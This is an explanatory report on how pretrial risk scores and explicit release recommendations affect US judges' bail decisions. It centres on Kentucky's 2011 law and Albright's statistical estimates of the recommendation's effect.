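# Risk scores versus explicit recommendations in pretrial and sentencing decisions

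## Scores, labels and recommendations in court

In much of the United States, judges get help from a statistical tool when they decide whether an accused person waits for trial in jail, or how to punish someone after a conviction. The tool uses the person's record and circumstances to compute a risk score, a number that ranks the chance of missed court dates, rearrest or reoffending. Often the judge also gets an explicit recommendation, such as releasing the person without asking for money. A court can supply the score without the recommendation, although people usually refer to both as "the algorithm". Researchers have tried to work out which of the two changes what judges do, and why.

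Pretrial tools are common. In *Where Are PRAI Being Used*, the advocacy project Mapping Pretrial Injustice counted 11 whole states and 178 more counties using one of the main national tools.

### What the judge decides

Soon after an arrest, a judge sets the terms of the accused person's release until trial. The lightest is release on one's own recognizance, which requires only a promise to return to court. An unsecured bond adds a sum that the person owes only if they fail to return. Money bail is a sum the person must pay before leaving jail, and a judge can sometimes order detention outright. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses "lenient bail" for release with no payment required, and this report uses the same term.

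By law, the judge should set the lowest bail that will bring the person back to court and keep the public safe, so the decision is largely a forecast, and it is made quickly. WCPO's *One decision, made in minutes* (2026) describes municipal judges in Cincinnati deciding bail at a first appearance, often before prosecutors have taken the evidence to a grand jury. In Kentucky the judge usually decides by telephone. A pretrial officer employed by the court interviews the defendant and calls the judge within 24 hours of booking. Albright listened to eight recorded calls that the state had put online, in which the judge heard the defendant's name and age, the charges, an account of the incident from the police report, and the risk information. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge. Judges elsewhere may hear more. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment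 (PSA)* lists arguments from both lawyers and the person's circumstances alongside the score.

A bail decision made in a few minutes by phone can keep someone in jail for months. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. In New York State in 2024, only 9% of people posted bail at their first hearing and 19% within five days, according to John Jay College figures cited in Davis Vanguard's *Racial Disparities Persist in New York's Bail System Despite Reform Efforts* (2026). Bail rules vary by state and change over time. California's Supreme Court ruled in April 2026 that judges there cannot hold most defendants without bail and must set any bail at a reasonably attainable amount, as Davis Vanguard's *SF Public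 Defender Interns Launch Court Watch Study to Monitor Compliance* (2026) reports.

At sentencing, the judge chooses a convicted defendant's punishment, which may be prison, jail, probation, or diversion (a sentence served in place of incarceration). The judge knows far more about the case than before trial, and has to weigh what the person deserves as well as what the person might do next. A risk tool helps only with predicting what the person might do. The American Constitution Society (2018) published a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, which adopted risk tools in the hope of locking up fewer low-risk people. Judges make the final decision both before trial and at sentencing. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan note in *Judging Risk* that states have made these tools advisory rather than mandatory.

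### From twelve questions to one word

The parts of Kentucky's 2011 pretrial checklist are easy to see separately because none of it is hidden. The state's pretrial agency fitted a regression to its own court records to weight each fact about a defendant by how well it predicted pretrial misconduct (missing court or being rearrested while awaiting trial). Officers then only had to ask twelve yes-or-no questions and add up the weights.

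Ray is an invented defendant whom police have arrested for shoplifting, a misdemeanour. He moved to the county eight months ago and works part-time. He has an open trespass case and an older misdemeanour conviction, and he once missed a court date in the older case.

| Question | Answer that adds points | Points | Ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified local address, and in the area for the past 12 months? | No | 2 | 2 |
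| Verified means of support? | No | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge a Class A, B or C felony? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending? | Yes | 7 | 7 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case? | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier missed date for a criminal traffic violation? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanour convictions? | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Prior felony convictions? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
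| Prior violent crime convictions? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse? | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape? | Yes | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony? | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **24** | **13** |

Ray's risk score is 13 out of a possible 24. More than half of it comes from the open trespass case.

Kentucky sorted scores into three risk labels: low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) and high (14 to 24). The officer told the judge only the label. Ray, who scores 13, is therefore "moderate", and so is a defendant whose only points come from a single pending case. If Ray lost his part-time job and had nobody supporting him, he would gain one point and become "high". The label omits most of the information in the score and makes a one-point difference at a cut-off look like a difference in kind. It also gives no probability, so a judge who hears "moderate"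 knows that the tool ranks Ray above the low group but not how often people like him miss court.

### Where the recommendation comes from

Kentucky's risk assessment gave defendants a label but made no recommendation to the judge until 8 June 2011, when House Bill 463 took effect. The law added a recommendation of lenient bail for defendants labelled low or moderate risk, but did not change the twelve questions, the points or the labels. It made no recommendation for defendants labelled high risk, either for lenient bail or for jail.

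*Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, uses stronger language than the word "recommendation" suggests. Under it, a court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant on an unsecured bond or on recognizance. The court must release a moderate-risk defendant on the same terms, but also consider extra conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. Albright reports that in practice a judge could avoid these requirements by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk". This makes lenient bail a default, which stands unless the judge gives a reason to depart from it (an override).

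No statistic required the recommendation for lenient bail to stop at a score of 14. Albright found that 90% of cases fell in the low or moderate range and so qualified for lenient bail under the new law. Before the law, judges had granted lenient bail in 32% of cases. To match that practice, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off near 4, and Ray, at 13, would have had no recommendation in his favour. A cut-off of 2 would have signalled that judges were being too lenient. Judges would receive very different recommendations under these cut-offs, even though the twelve questions and the ranking of defendants would be the same.

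Scores leave more to decide in bail than in housing. Some American counties score homeless people by need and hand out the available places in order of score. Because the number of places is fixed, the ranking nearly determines who gets one. Bail has no fixed number of releases. A judge could release a third of defendants or nine-tenths of them, and a ranking by risk doesn't determine how many. Someone has to decide how much jail time is justified to prevent a missed court date. In Kentucky the legislature decided, but people disagree about who should.

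### The Public Safety Assessment and its matrix

In July 2013 Kentucky replaced its checklist with the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation had developed from about 750,000 cases. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, explains how the PSA is calculated from nine factors covering the person's age, current charge and record. None of the factors concerns address, work or drugs, so Ray's job would no longer matter.

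The tool produces three forecasts, while Kentucky's old checklist produced one. Four of the factors go into a score for failure to appear in court, seven into a score for new criminal arrest, and five into a score for new violent arrest, with several factors used in more than one score. Staff convert the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6 and the last to a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. Kentucky law requires labels, so the state uses a version that also gives levels such as low, moderate and high, according to a Stanford Law School (2019) fact sheet.

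New Mexico had introduced the PSA in 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested it on 10,872 felony cases from two of those districts. Among released defendants, 90% of those in the lowest category for failure to appear made their court dates, compared with 48.5% in the highest. On the scale for new criminal activity, the share with no new criminal activity fell from 92% in the lowest category to about 60% in the highest. The scores do separate defendants by risk, but even those in the highest category for new criminal activity will more likely than not avoid it, and a judge still has to decide whether a 60% chance is high enough to release someone.

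Courts that use the PSA answer much of that question with a matrix. As APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes it, a team of local judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, jail staff and others draws a grid with one score along each side. The team assigns a release level to every box, and a second table lists the conditions for each level.

The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* assigns Risk Level 4 to a defendant who scores 4 for failure to appear and 4 for new criminal activity. The recommendation for Level 4 is release under intensive supervision, with two face-to-face meetings and two phone calls a month. A violence flag moves the defendant up to Level 5, where the recommendation is a detention hearing, with maximum supervision if the judge releases the person anyway.

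Other places would fill in the same grid differently, and APPR objects to part of what New Orleans did. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) says a matrix "should never include detention or financial conditions", because it treats detention as a legal question for a separate hearing. California Courts (2024) guidance for a different tool is similar. It says that the score measures risk, the matrix helps manage it, and the matrix applies only once the judge has decided on release. A sample matrix from Mesa County, Colorado, reproduced by the Bureau of Justice Assistance, crosses risk with the seriousness of the charge. This handles a case that the PSA grid handles badly, a first-time defendant with a very serious charge and a very low score.

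APPR also dislikes the word "recommendations" and prefers "presumptive" conditions, meaning starting points that further facts can change. The distinction seems thin, because a presumptive condition is still what the judge should ordinarily impose under a rule that local officials chose, and the judge has to depart from it to do otherwise.

### Four ways to use an algorithm

Albright arranges the possibilities along a line, from least to most reliant on the algorithm:

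1. The judge gets no algorithmic information.
2. The judge gets a prediction, as a score or a label, and nothing more.
3. The judge gets a prediction and a recommendation.
4. A rule based on the algorithm decides, and no judge does.

Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could hear a risk label with no advice attached. After that, they received advice as well. Later the state came close to automatic decisions for some minor charges. Adams Attorneys, a law firm, describes a programme under which people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours could, with some exclusions, be released before appearing in court if their PSA score was low enough.

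Many well-known studies of algorithms in court test whether an algorithm would make better decisions than a judge. Others measure what changes when a court adopts its first tool. If that tool comes with a matrix that converts predictions into recommendations, such a study can't show whether judges reacted to the prediction or to the recommendation. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs judges who always see the prediction but get the recommendation only some of the time.

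### How researchers look for an effect

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure how a recommendation affects release decisions. Each case is randomly assigned to either show the judge the recommendation or withhold it. The two groups of cases will be alike on average, so a difference in release rates too large to be due to chance must come from the recommendation. Recommendations can still affect the cases that come without one, because a judge who has read a hundred of them may start to reason the same way in those cases too.

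Legislatures rarely apply new laws at random, so much of the evidence from real courts relies on other comparisons, such as difference in differences. For example, suppose a new recommendation covers some cases and not others. Lenient bail rises from 40% to 55% in the covered cases, and from 20% to 25% in the rest. The rise in the uncovered cases suggests that something else, such as a full jail, would have raised the rate by 5 percentage points anyway. Subtracting that from the 15-point rise gives an estimated effect of 10 percentage points, or a 25% increase relative to the starting rate of 40%. Studies in this field use both measures, which can make the same effect sound very different. The estimate is valid only if the rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the recommendation. Researchers usually check whether the rates moved together beforehand, which can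 support this assumption but can't prove it.

Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Defendants who score 13 and 14 on Kentucky's checklist pose nearly the same risk, but of these two groups, the recommendation covers only those at 13. If lenient bail drops sharply between those two scores and falls only gently elsewhere, something at the cut-off is probably causing the drop. In Kentucky, the recommendation is not the only thing that changes there. Defendants at 14 are also labelled "high", and the share with a prior felony conviction jumps from around 40% to 60%. A single comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes. Albright therefore measures the drop before the law, when the label and the felony records already changed at 14 but there was no recommendation, and subtracts it from the drop afterwards. This method is called difference in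 discontinuities. Both methods estimate effects for people near the cut-off, and the results may not hold for someone with a score of 2.

### The outcome nobody sees

All these methods can measure what judges decide, but it is much harder to establish whether they decided well, because a person in jail cannot skip court or commit a crime on the street. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then disappears, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have turned up on time. McKay points out that this difference may push judges towards harshness, since only lenient mistakes can embarrass them.

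Detention also leaves gaps in the data, because no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, a judge releases 60, and 12 of those miss court. The failure rate among the released is 20%. For all 100, it could be anything from 12%, if all 40 jailed defendants would have appeared, to 52%, if none would have. The jailed 40 probably don't resemble the released 60, because the judge had reasons for choosing between them and some of those reasons aren't recorded in the court's database. The New Mexico figures have the same limit because Severson and colleagues had to leave out defendants who stayed in custody throughout.

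Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, comparing judges can partly show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 miss court, while a more lenient colleague releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 19 miss court. If the colleague would have released everyone the stricter judge did, the extra 20 people account for 7 extra failures, a rate of 35%. That is higher than the 20% rate among the first 60, so the stricter judge had some ability to identify riskier defendants. Outcomes for the 20 defendants whom both judges would jail remain unknown, but the comparison narrows the possible failure rate for the whole group to between 19% and 39%.

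## Three accounts of what moves a judge

Suppose a judge in Kentucky already knows that the checklist rates Ray as moderate risk. The pretrial officer then adds that state law recommends lenient bail for him. Ray's record and forecast have not changed. Should we expect the judge to decide differently?

Researchers give three accounts of what moves a judge. Some think a tool matters for the information it carries. If so, a judge who already has the risk score learns nothing new from a recommendation and should make the same decision without it. Others think a recommendation influences judges beyond the information it carries. A third group doubts that either the score or the recommendation matters much compared with the judge's habits and the courthouse's usual practices.

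### The score as information

Predicting who will miss court is difficult, and judges get little chance to improve at it because they never see how the people they jailed would have behaved. A judge who ranks defendants' risk badly will jail some people who would have returned to court and release others who were much more likely to miss it, so a better ranking could reduce both kinds of mistake.

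Suppose a court has 100 defendants. Half have a 10% chance of missing court and half have a 40% chance, but the judge can't tell which are which. If the judge releases 60 people, 30 from each half, the court should expect 15 missed dates (3 from the safer half and 12 from the riskier). An algorithm that could tell the halves apart would release all 50 of the safer defendants and 25 of the others. The court should still expect 15 missed dates, but it would jail 25 people instead of 40.

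Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues ran a far more careful version of this exercise on New York City cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They simulated what would have happened if the courts had followed an algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk. Their main result, as Albright reports it, was that handing bail decisions to the algorithm could cut the jail population by 42% with no change in crime.

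The simulation compares judges who have no algorithm with an algorithm that decides alone. A judge who receives the same forecasts may ignore them, misread them or care about something the algorithm leaves out. The 42% measures how much room there is for better prediction, but the simulation doesn't test how much of that improvement a court would get by giving its judges a score.

Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, and some of them described the scores as informative. Judge Johnson valued a neutral assessment when the prosecutor and the defence lawyer were each pushing a side. Judge Williams found the score most useful when it was very high or very low, since a middling score only put the person where she would have expected most people to be. She doubted some of the inputs, which came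 from defendants themselves, but still relied on the score in hearings where she had little time or evidence.

Kentucky's recommendation followed mechanically from the label, so a judge who knew the label could have worked out the recommendation. Albright argues that if tools work only by informing judges, the recommendation should have had no effect there.

"No effect" is a precise prediction, but a defender of it could explain an observed effect in two ways. First, the judge may not have known the label, in which case hearing the recommendation reveals the label too. Second, a label gives no probability, so a judge who hears that the legislature wants moderate-risk defendants released might infer that moderate risk isn't very high. The recommendation would then be informative even to a judge who knew the label. This inference seems less plausible for a judge who has already released hundreds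 of moderate-risk defendants and seen what they did.

### The recommendation as protection

In Albright's model, the judge's forecast stays the same but the stakes change, and the judge cares only about blowback. A judge who grants lenient bail to someone who is then rearrested appears to have made a mistake. A judge who set money bail for the same person looks prudent, even if the person paid, got out and offended, so misconduct after money bail brings the judge no blowback. But money bail can still bring some blowback, because it may leave the defendant in jail and nobody can confirm that jail was necessary.

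This leaves two expected costs to compare. Money bail costs the judge the chance of detention times the cost of a detention. Lenient bail costs the chance of misconduct times the cost of misconduct. The judge picks whichever is cheaper, and therefore sets money bail if:

c(detention) / c(misconduct) < P(misconduct) / P(detention)

Suppose a detention is a loss of 1 to the judge and a case of misconduct is a loss of 10. Ray has an 8% chance of misconduct if the judge grants lenient bail, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. The expected loss is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for money bail and 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 for lenient bail, so the judge sets money bail. (In the form of the rule, 0.1 is less than 0.16.) Then the legislature recommends lenient bail. If Ray misses court, the judge can now point to the statute, so the loss from misconduct falls by half, to 5. The expected loss for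 lenient bail is now 0.08 × 5 = 0.4, which is less than 0.5, so the judge grants lenient bail. (In the form of the rule, 0.2 is more than 0.16.) The judge's estimate of Ray's chance of misconduct hasn't changed.

Assume the same numbers as before, with everyone having a 50% chance of failing to pay. Without the recommendation, this judge grants lenient bail to people with up to a 5% chance of misconduct. With it, the limit rises to 10%, so bail changes only for people between those two limits. Defendants labelled high risk have no recommendation in Kentucky, so nothing should change for them. The model therefore predicts more lenient bail only among low- and moderate-risk defendants, which is the pattern Albright reports.

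The judge in this model minds Ray being in jail only because of how it looks, which is surely unfair to most judges. But the prediction holds as long as judges give some weight to blame, in addition to whatever else they care about.

There is plenty of evidence that judges think about blame. Judges in one of Esthappan's counties had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow. Judge Hall admitted to citing the risk score as a justification when a victim wanted someone locked up and he was inclined to set a bond. At the start of most hearings Esthappan watched, the judge announced that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When the score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and moved on. Being harsher than the score suggested did not hurt them politically, so they could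 cite the score for protection when they wanted to be lenient and ignore it otherwise.

These stories support the idea that judges look for cover. They are much weaker evidence that the cover comes from a recommendation, because Judge Hall was citing a score. In two of Albright's own examples, the trouble also came from a risk rating. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and part of the complaint was that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist was uneasy about letting someone go after a tool had rated them high risk. Albright also mentions New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, but a law that forces a release is more than a recommendation.

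If a risk label already gives a judge some protection from blame, an explicit recommendation adds less. It probably still adds some, since "the legislature recommends release" is a better defence than "he was only moderate risk".

### When disagreeing is costly

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a judge who faces worse consequences for a mistake after departing from a recommendation. Albright's main argument is instead that following a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge.

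In the model, a designer builds an algorithm that recommends jail or release. A judge sees the recommendation and also has information that the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answers questions in court. Both want to avoid jailing people who would have behaved and releasing people who won't, but the judge feels an extra loss when a mistake went against the recommendation. For example, a needless detention might count as a loss of 1 and a bad release as a loss of 3, with either loss doubled for the judge if the decision went against the recommendation.

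| | No recommendation | Recommendation to release | Recommendation to jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of jailing someone who would have behaved | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of releasing someone who offends or misses court | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Highest chance of a bad outcome at which the judge still releases | 25% | 40% | 14% |

The last row comes from comparing expected losses. Without a recommendation, release and jail have equal expected losses when the chance of a bad outcome is 25%, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. A recommendation to release raises that threshold to 40%, and a recommendation to jail lowers it to about 14%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 30% would therefore jail the defendant without a recommendation, but release the defendant if the recommendation were to release.

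McLaughlin and Spiess also let the recommendation carry information, which would change the judge's 30% estimate itself. If the judge already has the full score, the recommendation adds no information and only shifts the point of balance. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that the designer should then add no explicit recommendation, because it can only distort the decision. The judge sometimes knows something the algorithm doesn't, and a judge who is afraid to disagree doesn't use that knowledge. They prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none.

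This conclusion depends on the judge and the designer agreeing about how bad each mistake is. Kentucky's legislature clearly disagreed with its judges, since it recommended lenient bail far more often than they had been granting it. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that when the two disagree, a judge's reluctance to depart from the recommendation may improve decisions by the designer's standards, even though some of the judge's knowledge goes unused.

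The model also implies that recommendations matter most in hard cases. A judge who is sure how a defendant will behave sees no risk of a mistake, so the penalty for a mistaken departure doesn't affect the decision. For the same reason, McLaughlin and Spiess expect people with less experience, or less information about the case, to rely more on a recommendation. Recommendations should therefore have a bigger effect at a bail hearing lasting a few minutes than at a sentencing hearing.

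One of their explanations for why disagreeing with a recommendation would hurt a judge is institutional. Departures that go wrong attract audits and lawsuits, and whoever evaluates the judge's reasoning may know how the case turned out, which the judge did not. They concede that this pressure is lopsided, since releasing someone against a recommendation to detain can end in a scandal, while a needless detention usually goes unnoticed.

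That lopsidedness makes it hard to use the model to explain Kentucky. Because no one will ever notice a needless detention, the extra penalty for it drops out of the table. The figure for a recommendation to release then falls from 40% back to 25%, which means the recommendation has no effect. Kentucky's law recommended release and never recommended jail, so if fear of blame explains what happened there, it has to be in the way Albright describes, where the recommendation makes a bad release more forgivable.

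McLaughlin and Spiess's other explanation is psychological and avoids this difficulty. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. If judges take the recommendation as their reference point, they will feel a needless detention as a loss compared with having followed the advice. Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would make exactly the choices in the table. On this account, a recommendation to release would influence judges even if nobody were scrutinizing their decisions.

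### Cover, defaults and anchors

A recommendation could give a judge reputational cover, which affects decisions through the judge's concern about what other people will think afterwards. It could also change decisions as a default or as an anchor, and court statistics might look the same in all three cases.

A default influences a judge because departing from it takes effort, either time or an explanation. In Kentucky a couple of words were enough, but even that little effort can matter to someone with a queue of calls. McLaughlin and Spiess include a variant of their model in which every departure carries a penalty, whether or not it turns out to be a mistake. If the penalty is high enough, the judge will follow a recommendation that they know to be wrong. This is a reasonable description of a court that demands paperwork for every override, though it sounds far-fetched as psychology.

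Anchoring happens earlier, while the judge is still forming a view. The first suggestion someone hears pulls their estimate towards it, even if they believe they are deciding freely. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments by Green and Chen, and by Fogliato and colleagues in medical imaging, in which people followed an algorithm more closely when they saw its advice at the start than when they had to give a provisional judgment first.

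A court could separate these mechanisms. Keeping the recommendation confidential would remove the cover and leave the default and the anchor in place. Requiring a reason for every decision, including those that match the recommendation, would weaken the default. Asking the judge for a provisional decision before revealing the recommendation would weaken the anchor. Kentucky's law combined all three mechanisms, because the legislature enacted the recommendation publicly, judges had to give a reason to depart from it, and they heard it on the call before they decided. Albright concludes that algorithms can affect decisions "through preferences as well as predictions", which is broad enough to include any of these mechanisms.

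### Habit and the courthouse

The sceptical view is that judges usually keep to their workplace's settled practices when an advisory tool is introduced. Garrett and Monahan take this view, as does Megan Stevenson, whose *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined Kentucky's experience. According to Esthappan's summary, Stevenson found that judges' use of the tool rose sharply and then, as the initial bureaucratic support waned, fell just as sharply.

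A judge can refer to a tool constantly without being much influenced by it. Judge Miller, one of Esthappan's interviewees, recommended following it for anyone you were going to release on recognizance, and otherwise treating it like lane markings that you sometimes need to cross. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing about a tenth of a gram of crack. The score was high and pretrial staff recommended maximum conditions or electronic monitoring, but she rejected both the score and the recommendation because they reflected a long criminal history. Several months later, Esthappan watched her decide six cases in half an hour from a standard script. In the seventh, a public defender was arguing for release based on a low score when she interrupted and ordered detention because the case involved a high-capacity magazine. Both decisions may have been right, but she based each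 on her own view of the charge, and in the drug case the explicit recommendation influenced her no more than the score did.

According to Esthappan's review of earlier research, judges in a courthouse that the sociologist Angèle Christin studied saw risk scores as a way to supervise and deskill them, and effectively ignored the scores. Court officers sometimes adjust what they enter until the tool produces the result they already favoured, so local habit shapes the score before the judge hears it.

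A judge may also agree with a recommendation but be unable to act on it, and changing how the tool presents risk would not help. Judge Davis told Esthappan that she imposed punitive conditions more often than she wanted to because her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere for homeless people to go.

On this view, adding a recommendation to a score should have a small effect, or a larger one that lasts only while administrators are pushing it. Judges who receive the same recommendation should also differ widely in what they do with it.

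Habit and culture can explain almost any result, because a culture can be called resistant when judges ignore a recommendation and receptive when they follow it. Fading is the most useful prediction because it could turn out false, but it could have other causes. Recommendations might give judges less cover after someone released on a recommendation commits a notorious crime. Albright cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That would make sense if the fear of blame rises and falls with the news.

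Interviews with 27 judges also can't establish how common any of this is, and judges have some reason to stress their independence when a researcher asks. Judges appeared more compliant in a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan reviews. In that survey, 63% said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. Perhaps some judges go along with a tool they don't particularly agree with. Or perhaps they would have made most of those decisions anyway, so adherence alone is poor evidence of influence.

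### Where the accounts part

If adding a recommendation changes many decisions by judges who already have the score, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that tools only inform. Finding no change would be consistent with that idea, but equally consistent with judges deciding out of habit, so it would not distinguish between the two explanations.

If recommendations do change decisions, comparing the effects of advice to release and advice to jail can help explain why. A default or an anchor should move judges toward either release or jail. The institutional pressures McLaughlin and Spiess describe should mostly make judges afraid to release someone against advice, so advice to jail should have the larger effect. Participants in online experiments have no voters or newspapers to worry about, so if a recommendation changes their decisions, reputational cover can't be the reason.

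Time is the main test for the sceptics, who expect judges to drift back to their old ways.

Overrides provide another test. A judge who sees a downside to disagreeing with a recommendation should do so only when they know something important, and those overrides should turn out better than the recommendation would have. There is no reason to expect this if judges override out of habit. Finally, judges may follow the same recommendation for some defendants but not for others with the same score. If only information mattered, this should happen only when the judge knows something else relevant to the person's risk.

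## Kentucky 2011: a recommendation added to an unchanged score

Bail decisions changed immediately and substantially when House Bill 463 added a recommendation to Kentucky's existing risk labels in June 2011. Albright's study of that change is strong evidence that a recommendation has an effect of its own. It gives much less support to the common claim that people respond more to recommendations than to scores, because the label also matters a good deal.

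### Which cases the study covers

Albright used Kentucky court records of bail decisions from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013. The sample starts on the day the state revised its checklist, because earlier cases would have mixed a change in the labels with the change in the law. The revision raised a pending case from 5 points to 7, lowered an earlier missed court date from 4 points to 2, and moved the start of the "high" label from 13 points to 14. The sample ends in June 2013 because Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment the next month. It covers about twelve weeks before the recommendation was added and two years after.

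The records contain each defendant's label but not the score, so Albright rebuilt the scores from the answers to the twelve questions.

House Bill 463 ran to about 150 pages and changed much more than bail. After reading the bill and interviewing practitioners, Albright identified one other change likely to distort the comparison. Police now had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. Fewer minor cases therefore reached judges, so the low-risk defendants they saw would probably have faced more serious charges after the law than before it. Albright used the Louisville police department's written procedures to identify the affected offences and dropped them from both periods. She also kept only the first bail decision in each case. The paper's text gives the final sample as about 131,000 cases, but the main results table lists 142,466.

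### The rise in lenient bail

Before the law, judges granted lenient bail to 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. That rate jumped by 15 to 20 percentage points when the recommendation took effect. The rate for high-risk defendants, who had no recommendation, did not rise similarly. Using them as the comparison group in a difference in differences analysis, Albright estimates that the law raised the rate of lenient bail by about 15 points, an increase of roughly half. Her estimates are 16.1 points with every control included and 17.2 with the fewest. The standard error is about 2 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

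Controlling for the judge, the county, the charge, the month and the defendant's race and gender barely changes the result. The rise is therefore hard to attribute to, say, lenient judges handling more of the cases after June.

The Intercept (2020) reports a similar figure, a 13-point rise in people released without having to post bail in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory. The two figures are fairly consistent, since a 15-point rise in lenient bail for the 90% of defendants labelled low or moderate risk, with no change for everyone else, would produce an overall rise of 13.5 points.

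The increase appears at every score from 0 to 13, with estimates between 10 and 20 percentage points. For defendants with a score of 0, it was 14.8 points on a starting rate of 60%, an increase of a quarter. For those with a score of 13, like Ray, it was 10.1 points on a starting rate of 18%, an increase of more than half. The recommendation therefore helped defendants like Ray less than those with a clean record in percentage points, but more relative to their starting rate.

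High-risk defendants received lenient bail at nearly the same rate before and after the law, which is evidence against two other explanations for the recommendation's apparent effect. If judges had simply absorbed a general message that the legislature wanted fewer people in jail, some of that leniency should have reached people with 14 or 15 points. If judges had instead taken the lack of a recommendation as a hint to be harsh, the rate in this comparison group would have fallen, making the recommendation look more powerful than it was.

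Lenient bail and release from jail are also different outcomes. The American Constitution Society reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67%. Many people can pay money bail, so the recommendation saved them money rather than time in jail. Judges could also revisit a bail decision after 24 hours if the defendant was still in custody, and Albright's figures exclude those second decisions.

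### Thirteen points or fourteen

Albright also compares defendants on either side of the moderate/high cut-off. After the law, scoring just below the cut-off rather than just above it raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. Judges granted lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so someone like Ray was about 80% more likely to get it than a person with one more point.

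About half of that gap, 6.5 points, existed before the law, when only the label and the share of defendants with felony convictions changed at a score of 14. The difference in felony convictions was nearly the same in both periods, which supports subtracting the earlier gap from the later one. The remaining 6.2 points are Albright's first estimate of the recommendation's effect on borderline defendants. She expresses this as an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% rate at a score of 14.

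That percentage depends on the base. The 16% is for people whom the officer described as high risk. Relative to the 18% rate for defendants who scored 13 before the law, the same 6.2 points is an increase of about a third.

The two methods also give different estimates for defendants who scored 13, with 10.1 points from the difference in differences and 6.2 from the comparison at the cut-off. The first compares these defendants with high-risk defendants as a whole, while the second fits a trend on each side of the cut-off and measures the gap between the trends there. Scores are whole numbers, so each trend is fitted to only a handful of scores, and before the law some of those scores had very few people. Only 22 defendants in those twelve weeks scored 18. The gap before the law is therefore estimated much less precisely than the gap after it, and that imprecision carries over to the 6.2-point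 estimate.

### Judges who had not been using the label

The biggest problem with attributing the 6.2 points to the recommendation is that House Bill 463 both added the recommendation and required judges to consider the risk label, which had been optional. Before the law, some judges may have set bail without asking about the label, though court records don't show what they and the officer discussed on the phone. Those judges would first have heard that a defendant was "moderate" on the same call as the recommendation, so part of their response could have been to the label.

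Albright handles this with some algebra. Three things can contribute to the gap between 13 and 14:

- R is the effect of the recommendation.
- L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high".
- F is the effect of the difference in prior felony convictions.

Let u be the share of cases in which judges used the label before the law. Since every judge had to consider the label afterwards, the two gaps are:

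After the law: R + L + F = 12.7

Before the law: (u × L) + F = 6.5

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

R + (1 − u) × L = 6.2

The recommendation would account for all 6.2 points if judges had always used the label (u = 1). If they had rarely used it, most of the 6.2 points could come from judges hearing the label for the first time.

Albright estimates u from the other cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. Before the law neither group had a recommendation, and afterwards judges were supposed to give lenient bail to both. A gap at this cut-off should therefore come from the label alone. Defendants just below it were 7.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it before the law, and 9.9 points more likely after it. If the gap was smaller before the law only because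 some judges weren't using the label, then 7.9 = u × 9.9, so u is 0.80, meaning that judges had been using the label in about four cases out of five.

With u at 0.80, the recommendation's effect is:

R = 6.2 − (0.2 × L)

The gap before the law limits L, the remaining unknown, because 0.8 × L + F = 6.5. A felony conviction shouldn't make a judge more lenient, so F is at least zero and L is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. A "moderate" label shouldn't make a judge harsher than a "high" label would, so L is also at least zero. These limits put the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is the source of Albright's headline figure of a 30–40% increase. Among 100 defendants like Ray, about five or six more would get lenient bail because of the recommendation.

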